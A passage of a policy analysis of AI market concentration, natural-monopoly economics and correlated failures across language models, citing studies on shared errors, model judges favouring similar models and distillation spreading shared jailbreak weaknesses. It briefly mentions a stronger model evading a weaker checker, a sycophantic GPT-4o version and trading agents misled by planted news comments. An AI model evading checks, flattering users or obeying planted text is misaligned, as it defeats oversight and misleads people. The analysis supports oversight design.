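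Shifting work to a rival's model may be a reasonable trade for ordinary errors, but it is a bad one if that model is more likely to be misaligned and could cause a catastrophe on its own. A cap should therefore come with a minimum safety standard, so that a provider cannot win critical work just because the leader has reached its limit. Regulators could also apply the cap only to critical work and leave customers free to choose a provider for everything else.

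Exit plans and standby contracts avoid much of this cost, because the second model does little work until the first one fails. Customers may accept a weaker model for that purpose. When Fable 5 refuses a request, Anthropic already passes it to the older Opus 4.8, according to InfoCom. A customer without a plan might also end up on a worse model after a sudden shutdown, without a chance to test it first.

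A 30% cap is impossible to meet if fewer than four providers pass the safety standard. The regulator could then suspend the cap or keep some critical jobs with people and conventional software until more providers qualify. Suspending the cap would be cheaper, but it would allow one provider to become indispensable when regulators had the fewest alternatives.

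## Whether economies of scale defeat the policy

A 30% cap requires at least four providers, and a diversity mandate requires at least two base models. If one developer can always serve the market more cheaply than several, its rivals will keep closing or being bought, and governments will have to pay to replace them. The size of a single developer's cost advantage depends mostly on how much developers spend on training models compared with running them.

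### What makes a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can make its whole output for less than two firms each making part of it, regardless of how many firms the industry has today. Economists call such costs subadditive, meaning that C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for every way of splitting the output, where C(Q) is the lowest cost of producing a quantity Q.

In the simplest case, a developer pays F to train a model and then c for each answer. One developer giving Q answers spends F + cQ. Two developers sharing the same customers spend 2F + cQ between them, so a single developer is always cheaper. But the same is true of any product with a one-off development cost and a constant cost per copy, including video games, and few people expect one studio to end up making every game.

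The size of the saving is therefore more useful than the label "natural monopoly". If V is the total cost of running the models, having n developers instead of one raises total costs by a fraction (n − 1) × F/(F + V). Legal writers also disagree about the label. McNish (2026, *Vermont Law Review*) complains that theorists have made natural monopoly a "unicorn" that never exists in practice, and proposes a five-part test to replace the theory.

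### The case that AI is one

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) concluded that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies. One reason is that training takes a great deal of computing power and answering a query takes little, so the average cost per query keeps falling as customers send more of them. The other is that the first application on the market learns from real customers before any competitor can, which improves its answers and brings in more customers and more data, until eventually nobody can catch up.

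Narechania's main concerns are privacy, accuracy and bias. Where a natural monopoly exists, he generally prefers regulating it to promoting competition, so the economy would still depend on a single system.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, made the stronger claim that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. They wrote when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Brookings' summary, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, adds that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. These economies of scope would disadvantage the specialised models that a regulator might want as a second opinion, such as one trained only on power flows.

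Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4 and described the competition as fierce. They still saw a growing force towards monopoly, because training costs were rising so fast that a market of any given size could support fewer and fewer developers. But they also expected the market to grow, and could not tell whether it would grow faster than training costs.

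Suppose customers pay AI developers $8 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer has to train a new model every year for $1 billion. The market can support eight developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading models has roughly tripled each year (a factor of 3.09). If the cost of training triples each year while the $8 billion only doubles, the market can support just two developers after three years. If both triple, it can still support eight.

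*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 RAND paper by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, gives five criteria for judging whether base models are a natural monopoly: a uniform product, economies of scale, costs that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market, network effects (a product becoming more valuable as more people use it), and economies of scope. Base models plainly have economies of scale and scope. A failed developer can sell its chips but cannot recover what it spent on training. It is harder to say whether the models are interchangeable and whether extra users improve them much.

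### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that these analyses are out of date. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, both work on AI risk, but this essay is about prices and innovation. They set existential risk aside in a footnote as a separate question.

They argue that fast followers can match the leading model within months at a fraction of the cost, and that training costs little relative to the demand for AI. They also think user data matters less than it used to, and that customers will pay for several models because the models differ. If AI did prove to be a natural monopoly, they would advise doing nothing for now, because a few leaders with low-cost followers may be close to the best arrangement for innovation.

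Goldstein and Salib begin their reply with a factory that makes table-tennis balls. If one factory can supply the world, a second is a waste, but if the first is at capacity, a rival may be able to build the next one just as cheaply. The comparison suits data centres, which do reach capacity, but not a trained model, which its owner can copy to any number of data centres for almost nothing. A second developer therefore always duplicates some training. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this by calling a follower's investment "in some sense" a deadweight loss, and in effect they argue that the loss is small.

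### How cheap it is to follow

Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why following is cheap. The first is an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance halves every eight months. But another Epoch estimate, which Goldstein and Salib cite in a footnote, is that the cost of training the newest models has been doubling every eight months.

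Putting the two estimates together shows what a follower would pay:

| How far the follower is behind | Compared with what the leader paid for the same ability | Compared with the leader's newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59% | 35% |
| 12 months | 35% | 13% |
| 24 months | 13% | 2% |

Following the leader by a year or two is cheap, but staying six months behind, the gap Goldstein and Salib emphasise, still costs about a third as much as leading. The cost of copying one particular old model keeps falling, but a follower that wants to stay six months behind has to match newer and newer models, so its costs double every eight months along with the leader's.

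Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months, so that a competitor could soon build a second line and compete on price. But a line built a few years later can still compete for the same traffic, while an AI model that matches the leader of two years ago can compete only for the work that customers still trust a model of that quality to do.

Their second reason is that performance improves only slowly with computing power. In the scaling law they cite, a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error about 12% higher, since 10^0.05 is about 1.12. Halving the error would take about a million times as much computing power.

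A small difference in error rates can matter a lot in long tasks, though. Suppose the leader's model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the follower's 99%. Few customers would notice the difference on a single question. But on a job with 100 steps, where any mistake spoils the result, the leader succeeds 90% of the time and the follower 37%. If AI agents run more of the economy without supervision, customers may be willing to pay more for the best model.

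### DeepSeek's training bill

The main example of a fast follower is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a considerably better model, for just over $5 million. By then OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-4o, which Goldstein and Salib consider only slightly better than V3.

DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, priced at chip rental rates. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this in a footnote. They reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out such costs, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research.

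The comparison with OpenAI is fair within limits. The low figure is the cost of repeating V3, which is worth less each month. A developer that wants to keep up also has to pay for research on its next model, and DeepSeek's publication of its old methods doesn't remove that cost. Goldstein and Salib cite an even lower figure of $294,000 for DeepSeek's R1, but that is the cost of teaching V3 to reason and doesn't include V3 itself.

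The essay also gives two different figures for the saving. In one place DeepSeek's V3 costs $5 million against $100 million for GPT-4, or a twentieth as much, and in another it costs a tenth as much and arrives "just a year after" GPT-4. The releases were about 21 months apart. At Epoch's rate of halving, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen to about $16 million by then, so V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts by a factor of three rather than twenty.

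Followers may also depend on the leader. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Followers could lose this option if the leader kept its best model for internal use. Training on the leader's outputs could also reproduce its models' faults, so competitors that do this might add little safety.

### The cost of duplication

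Goldstein and Salib then compare training costs with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at about $1 billion, the cost of running models for ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. At those costs, one developer would spend $6 billion, while two developers sharing the same customers would together spend $7 billion, or 17% more.

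Now suppose that training and running each cost $20 billion. One developer spends $40 billion. Four developers spend $80 billion on training and $20 billion on running, or $100 billion altogether, which is two and a half times as much. The ratio of training to running costs accounts for much of this difference:

| Assumption | Training | Running | Extra cost with two developers | Extra cost with four |
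|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's figures | $1 billion | $5 billion | 17% | 50% |
| A 2024 projection for OpenAI | $3 billion | $4 billion | 43% | 129% |
| Training and running cost the same | $20 billion | $20 billion | 50% | 150% |

The projection in the second row comes from the July 2024 Data Center Dynamics article that Goldstein and Salib cite for their running-cost figure. It reports that OpenAI's training and running costs together could reach $7 billion that year. The $5 billion in its headline is OpenAI's expected loss. About $3 billion of the $7 billion was for training, so a second developer would have added 43% to the total cost instead of 17%.

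Even that figure may be too low, because most of the computing power that developers use for research goes into experiments, not the final training of the models they release. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and about $2 billion on running its models. If a second developer had to repeat all of those experiments, total costs would rise by 71%. The true increase is probably smaller, because the second developer could learn some of the results from publications and from staff who change jobs.

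Growing use of AI pushes the ratio of training costs to running costs in the other direction. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that AI agents consume far more text per task than chatbots do, which can multiply use of the models. If developers train one model and run it for millions of agents all day, training becomes a smaller share of their total costs. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI has features of a natural monopoly, but it also provides evidence of this shift. It cites an estimate that Google might need $80 billion of hardware to answer all its search queries with a chatbot, while the chips that Meta used to train one of its early models cost $25 million.

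Low duplication costs don't guarantee that several developers will survive. If competition pushes prices down to the cost of running the models, no developer recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought the leading laboratories were close to this point in 2024. In many digital platform markets, companies also lost money for years before all but one or a few gave up.

Goldstein and Salib's own sketch of the year 2045 has this difficulty. Four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion, but fierce competition leaves each with a margin of only 1%, or $100 billion. If the companies have to pay for training out of that margin, none can spend more than $100 billion a year on it. On the trend that Korinek and Vipra describe, training costs would rise from $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 to more than $100 billion in 2029. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth in these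 costs to slow as training takes up more of the economy, so the companies might be able to afford it, but with little room for error.

### Whether more users make a better model

Goldstein and Salib argue that extra user data becomes less valuable as a company collects more, and that its value can eventually become negative. They cite a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The model had become excessively flattering, partly because its training had relied too much on users' approval.

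They also argue that the most important training method no longer needs much data from customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The developer needs good problems and simulated environments more than it needs customers.

The economists cited here mostly doubt that data will create a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement, and cite work by Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, calls fears of monopoly through data unjustified and overstated. Its main aim is to protect innovation from early antitrust action.

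But a large user base can help a developer indirectly. Network Law Review accepts that the ten-millionth user improves a model less than the first did, but points out that all those users still bring in revenue, which the developer can spend on exclusive data that small rivals can't afford. Free data is also becoming scarcer. One study found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs.

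Reinforcement learning may replace one advantage of size with another. Simulated environments are expensive to build, and a developer can reuse them regardless of how many customers it has, so they add to the fixed cost that favours a single firm. Some work is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model learning to be an electrician by watching video and directing a human's hands, and they doubt that this would count as user data. But a provider with agents already in thousands of workplaces would have more chances than a newcomer to learn from such work.

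### What the market shows

Competition over quality has been intense. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past two or three years. The gaps have also been small. Korinek and Vipra report that in November 2024, the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-place model, based on ratings from people's comparisons of anonymous answers.

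Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have kept up with closed models better than many people expected. Epoch estimated in 2024 that they were about a year behind the best closed models. In late 2025, using its own index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. These estimates support Goldstein and Salib's argument better than DeepSeek's training bill does, because they measure what followers achieved and don't depend on a company's reported costs. However, a model can do better on tests than in real work, especially if its developer trained it with those tests in mind.

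Prices have fallen as well. *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that an OECD quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about once a year. Goldstein and Salib point to OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million units of input text, and the more capable GPT-5, which cost $1.25. They date o3 to January 2025, but OpenAI released it that April, so the price fell faster than they say. But low prices don't rule out a later monopoly, because investors may be subsidizing them in the hope of raising prices once competitors have gone.

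Customers are much more concentrated than capabilities. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together received 69% of spending on generative AI. In January 2026, Frazier's *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* put OpenAI's share of the consumer market at about 60%. These figures cover different markets, so they don't show a decline. But in the earlier example of five systems, a 60% share was enough to make the safety of the whole economy depend on one system. Frazier wants more competition to promote innovation and safer products, but concedes that more laboratories may also make a loss of control more likely.

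The amounts that developers raise cast doubt on the idea that entry is cheap. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion. OpenAI's round was about a hundred times Goldstein and Salib's estimate of the cost of training GPT-5. Much of the money will pay for data centres that serve customers, and a newcomer could build those gradually as it grew. But it would still have to convince investors that it could survive against rivals with that much to spend.

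Elon Musk's xAI shows that a new company can reach the top. It had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, but it also had the backing of one of the world's richest people and data from his social network. Frazier names several smaller newcomers, including Poolside, Flower AI and Vana, but calls the signs of new competition "faint and flickering".

Other start-ups have stopped competing. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of keeping up played an important part in all three deals.

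The evidence so far fits an oligopoly better than a monopoly. Several developers can reach the frontier, cheaper models follow closely, and most customers use a few suppliers. That is probably enough for a diversity mandate that needs two or three base models, but it gives less support to a cap that needs ten providers.

### A lead that widens itself

Trailing laboratories have kept up partly because they did research in much the same way as the leaders. If AI starts to do the research, the leader's better model will give it an advantage in developing the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could put one laboratory so far ahead that it dominates the market.

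Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader. The leader's internal model makes its research 50% faster, while the follower's weaker model makes its research 20% faster. Over the next year, the leader makes progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace, and the follower makes 14.4 months' worth. The gap grows from 6 months' worth of progress to 9.6. It grows again the following year, and faster if the leader's new model speeds up research even more.

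The gap grows only if the leader keeps its best model to itself, because competitors that can buy the model can speed up too. A leader that cared mainly about staying ahead would have good reason to delay selling it. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools and requiring developers to share research results, though they note that openness has safety risks.

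Even a leader with exclusive tools may not extend its lead for long, because research gets harder. Suppose the first model takes 12 months to develop, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each model needs twice as much work as the last, the second takes 16 months and the third 21, so progress slows. If each needs only 1.2 times as much work, the second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7, so progress keeps accelerating. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

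Laboratories' reports about their own use of AI don't settle this. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and laboratories have since reported much larger shares. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If programming takes a third of researchers' time and AI does all of it instantly, research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

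People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to how useful AI is now. It is still a reason to measure finished research instead of relying on estimates by the laboratories' staff.

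OpenAI's history is mild evidence against a self-sustaining loop. In 2023 it had the best model, GPT-4, by a clear margin. By late 2024 many rivals had passed GPT-4, and several were level with OpenAI's newest model. But GPT-4 could do very little AI research, so we can't infer from this history what will happen when models can do most of it.

Experiments also need chips, and an AI that proposes ten times as many experiments is not much use if its developer can't run them. This limit may slow the whole industry, but it doesn't necessarily help followers. When AI systems do the research, a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Fewer competitors would then be able to stay close, even if progress was slow.

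### Which policies survive

Economies of scale come from training, so they mainly tend to reduce the number of base models. It is cheapest to train one model and let many companies sell products built on it. Competition law could keep those companies separate at almost no extra cost, but they would all share one base model, as in the haulage example. Only policies that require a second, independently trained model would increase costs much.

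If training costs stay small relative to running costs, all three kinds of policy can work, because several developers can cover their costs and merger control can stop them from combining. At Goldstein and Salib's ratio, a diversity mandate that kept a second developer in business would raise total costs by 17%, and a 30% cap that required four developers would raise them by 50%. Prices halve about once a year, so under the cap customers would get any given price about seven months later.

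Merger control is much weaker if training a model costs as much as running it. An authority can block a sale but can't make investors keep funding a company that loses money, and US law may allow a merger when one of the companies would otherwise fail. A 30% cap would then need subsidies, or prices high enough to support four developers.

A diversity mandate could still work if the second model doesn't have to be as good as the first. In the example with $20 billion for training and $20 billion for running, a second model of equal quality adds 50% to total costs. A model one year behind would cost about $2.5 billion to train, on Epoch's estimates, and would add only 6%. A grid operator might accept an older model for checking commands, since checking them is often easier than planning them. The regulator would have to make sure the second model had not simply learned from the first model's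 outputs.

A lead that kept widening would be harder to deal with. Competition law would not stop a leader that won on quality, and a cap would push some customers onto much worse models. A mandate could still require a weaker model to check the stronger one, but the stronger model might learn to evade the check. The most useful measures, such as giving competitors access to the leader's research tools, would have to come before the gap opened. These might keep several developers in the market but could also make their models more alike.

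Governments could instead pay for an independent base model. Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money would achieve much in a race where private investors already spend so heavily and Meta has reportedly offered engineers $100 million. They make an exception for a state project with a specific goal that the market is unlikely to pursue. Keeping a separately trained backup model available for power grids and hospitals could be such a goal, because each customer would rather buy the best model and let others pay for the backup.

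## How far different models fail together

A separately trained backup protects a power grid only if it fails on different inputs from the main model. Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and researchers have since run similar tests on language models. In most of these tests, models from different companies made many of the same mistakes, and in several, better models had more mistakes in common. The size of this overlap depends heavily on the baseline researchers compare it with, and the tests don't measure whether the models have similar goals.

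### What adding models can remove

Suppose a grid operator asks N models to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand and uses the average. Each model's error has variance σ², which measures how much the error changes from day to day. The average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the average forecast's error is then:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This follows from the variance of the sum of the N errors. Each error contributes its variance σ², and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes its covariance ρσ², so the sum has variance Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average.

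The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N covers errors specific to each model. One model's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate, so this term halves whenever the number of models, N, doubles. The term ρσ² covers errors the models share, and it doesn't depend on N. If all the models underestimate demand on cold mornings, so does their average, and adding another model with the same tendency doesn't correct it.

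The formula applies to averages, but when one model checks another, the operator needs to know how often both are wrong. If each fails on a share p of cases, both fail on a share p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. When failures are rare, even a weak correlation greatly increases this share. With p at 1%, the models fail together on 0.01% of cases if the correlation is zero, and on about 0.11%, or 11 times as often, if it is 0.1.

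### Seven models and 64 trades

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, applied the variance formula to AI traders. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per model in each scenario and removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained. They then correlated the remaining behaviour for each of the 21 pairs of models.

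Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with ratings from people who compared models' answers. Having the same provider made no significant difference (p = 0.39 with the ratings and 0.28 with MMLU-Pro).

The variance of a single model's remaining behaviour was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table shows how adding models would change the variance of the group's average at that correlation. The last column divides 0.021 by that variance to give the number of independent models whose average would vary as little.

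| Models averaged | Variance if independent | Variance at the measured correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.010 | 2.1 |

The finding about providers is weaker than it sounds. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any seven of them form 21 pairs, but only three of those pairs share a provider, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six, so the results are less certain than 21 independent observations would be.

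The link with capability could also arise because weak models trade erratically, which would lower their correlation with all the others. The models tested varied widely in ability, with MMLU-Pro scores from 35% to 88%. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that the remaining behaviour can include well-reasoned responses as well as errors. If two good models both react sensibly to an analyst's opinion, for example, their agreement raises the correlation.

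### When every trader reads the same news

Agreement between models can be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI agents traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The larger the AI agents' share of the market, the more closely the price followed the true value. When AI agents replaced all the noise traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.33 and 2.10, depending on the model.

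They then had all the agents read eight misleading news comments in every round, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. When AI agents replaced all the noise traders, the average gap grew to five to seven times what noise traders alone produced. With neutral comments, every order moved the price in the right direction. With the misleading comments, only 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

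These simulations don't show whether a mixture of models would have done better, because each market used copies of a single model. The agents also had explicit instructions to distrust the correct figure, so the test partly measured how well they follow instructions. Ross and colleagues ran each version of the misleading-news test only three times, and they point out that real markets have many assets and traders who adapt. In a real market, someone would probably have noticed the mispricing and bet against it.

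Their theory does cover mixtures. It divides the variation in each agent's behaviour into parts due to the model's family, to circumstances that all agents share, and to the individual agent. Suppose these account for 40, 30 and 30% of the variation. Two copies of one model then have a correlation of 0.7, and two models from different families have a correlation of 0.3. Using different families removes the 40%, but only giving the agents different information can remove the 30% due to shared circumstances. This is why the grid operator's protection model takes its own readings.

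### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other Stanford University's HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both answered incorrectly.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
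|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

Kim and colleagues, who compared many more pairs of models than Ross and colleagues, did find that models from the same company fail together slightly more often. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared company. On Hugging Face, where many developers build on the same open models, sharing an architecture added another 7.6 points.

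A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A regulator who only counted providers would have counted two and missed this similarity.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting on a legal benchmark. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but majority voting gives no way to identify which one. The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, so shared errors may not fully explain why it did worse than the best model.

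### When similar models check each other

A model that checks another's work may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem using a new measure of model similarity called CAPA. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it can use the probability a model gives to each answer as well as the answer it picks.

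For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

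Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This is a problem for a diversity mandate, because a grid operator would normally want both of its models to be capable.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) extended the comparison to forecasts. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect one source.

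The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". All three models face the same outcome, and this alone makes their errors move together. Suppose two forecasters choose unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the outcomes are "yes". Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

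### How distillation spreads weaknesses

Distillation is one reason models from different developers may fail alike. In distillation, a developer collects answers to many prompts from one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. The student picks up the teacher's skills, but it also learns from answers in which the teacher was wrong or its safeguards were weak. If several developers use the same teacher, their models become more alike even when they started from different base models.

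Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different attacks it took to get past the safeguards of every model in a group. If one attack works on all eight models, they share a serious fault, whereas an attacker who needs a separate attack for each model has to do eight times the work.

For a group of eight models from five developers, the average number of attacks needed was 5.4. The average fell to 4.1 after the group trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and to 3.8 after further training on answers attributed to a Claude model. In a less varied group of six, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

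Some of this decline may have come from the extra training, which can weaken a model's safeguards regardless of the teacher. Two other experiments suggest that this was not the only cause. In a group of ten small language models, the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. When 20 programs for recognising handwritten digits learned from one teacher, the number of attacks needed also fell, but the programs did not become noticeably easier to fool individually, so testing each model on its own in either experiment would have missed most of the danger.

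### How the baseline changes the result

Some of the reported similarity may arise because certain questions are hard for every model. Eckhardt and Lee gave the same kind of explanation for why separately written programs fail together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that earlier studies accounted for each model's overall accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question.

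Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. If all the questions were equally hard and the models' errors were independent, both models would be right or both would be wrong on 58% of questions. On this test the figure is 70.5%, even though the models' errors are independent within each half.

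Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They estimated a difficulty for every answer choice and an ability for every model, then looked for agreement between models that difficulty and ability could not explain. After this adjustment, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

But the new method can also hide real similarity. It estimates which questions are hard from which ones the models get wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, it treats those questions as difficult. When Jo and colleagues used it on OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no correlation between them, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

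Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or too alike for the method to work. The Hugging Face models were more varied, and their clusters matched developers and model families more closely than they matched the models' skills, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists there.

Errors in the answer key could also make models' mistakes look similar. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. Some of these may be very hard, but on others the key may be wrong and the models right. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, those questions make up about a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that makes real mistakes on 30%, but a third for a model that makes real mistakes on 6%. Better models would then seem to share more errors even if their real mistakes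 were unrelated.

Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) belongs to the same debate. Multiplicity, the variety among equally accurate models, can coexist with correlated errors. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 50 of those are the same cases. The models differ on 100 cases, yet they fail together on five times as many as the 10 expected if their errors were independent.

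A joint failure does an operator the same damage whether the models learned the same mistake or the question was hard for every model. If both of the grid operator's models approve a command that overloads a line, the line fails either way. But the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing one of the models can fix a mistake inherited from a common teacher, but if the emergency is hard for every available model, the operator needs better sensors, a fixed rule or a person.

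### Whether monoculture is bad

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than many people think. It deals mainly with hiring, where critics fear that a person rejected by one firm's algorithm will be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues had simulated a similar situation, in which each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random.

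Hedden and Raghavan reply that jobs matter more than interviews. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether firms use one algorithm or many. Firms that share a ranking can't all hire the same person, so most have to go further down the list.

They also show that one shared algorithm can be more accurate than several separate ones. In their simulations, firms that each used a separate algorithm hired better candidates than firms that shared an ordinary one. But firms did best when they shared an algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such an algorithm would be easy to build, since someone would still have to collect all the separate information.

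The argument about jobs doesn't apply to critical infrastructure. When an employer rejects one applicant, another gets the job, but a blackout in one city doesn't give another city more electricity. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work because those fields have a different structure from hiring, and power grids differ from hiring even more.

The argument for combining models applies better here. An average of several models could forecast demand more accurately than any one of them. But if all the grid's commands passed through a single combined system, whoever controlled that system would control the grid, so combining the models would improve accuracy but sacrifice fragmentation. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm is easier to inspect for bias, and a regulator with few staff might test one base model more thoroughly than ten.

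The objection to monoculture that they take most seriously is that it can hinder learning. If everyone follows the same algorithm, an option that does badly at first by chance may never get another try. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that don't share information are more likely to find out which of two options is better. Faults in AI could go unnoticed in a similar way. If every power company used the same model, none could discover a fault by comparing its record with that of a company using a different one.

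### Making models differ on purpose

*Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a developer with only one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. This depends on where the errors come from.

A model starts training from random settings and may train on its examples in random order. If errors come mainly from this randomness, the developer can train several models on the same data and get different mistakes. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the probability that all of them fail on a given case falls exponentially with the number of models. One condition is that the training method gives stable answers when the training data change slightly, and meeting it can require much more data.

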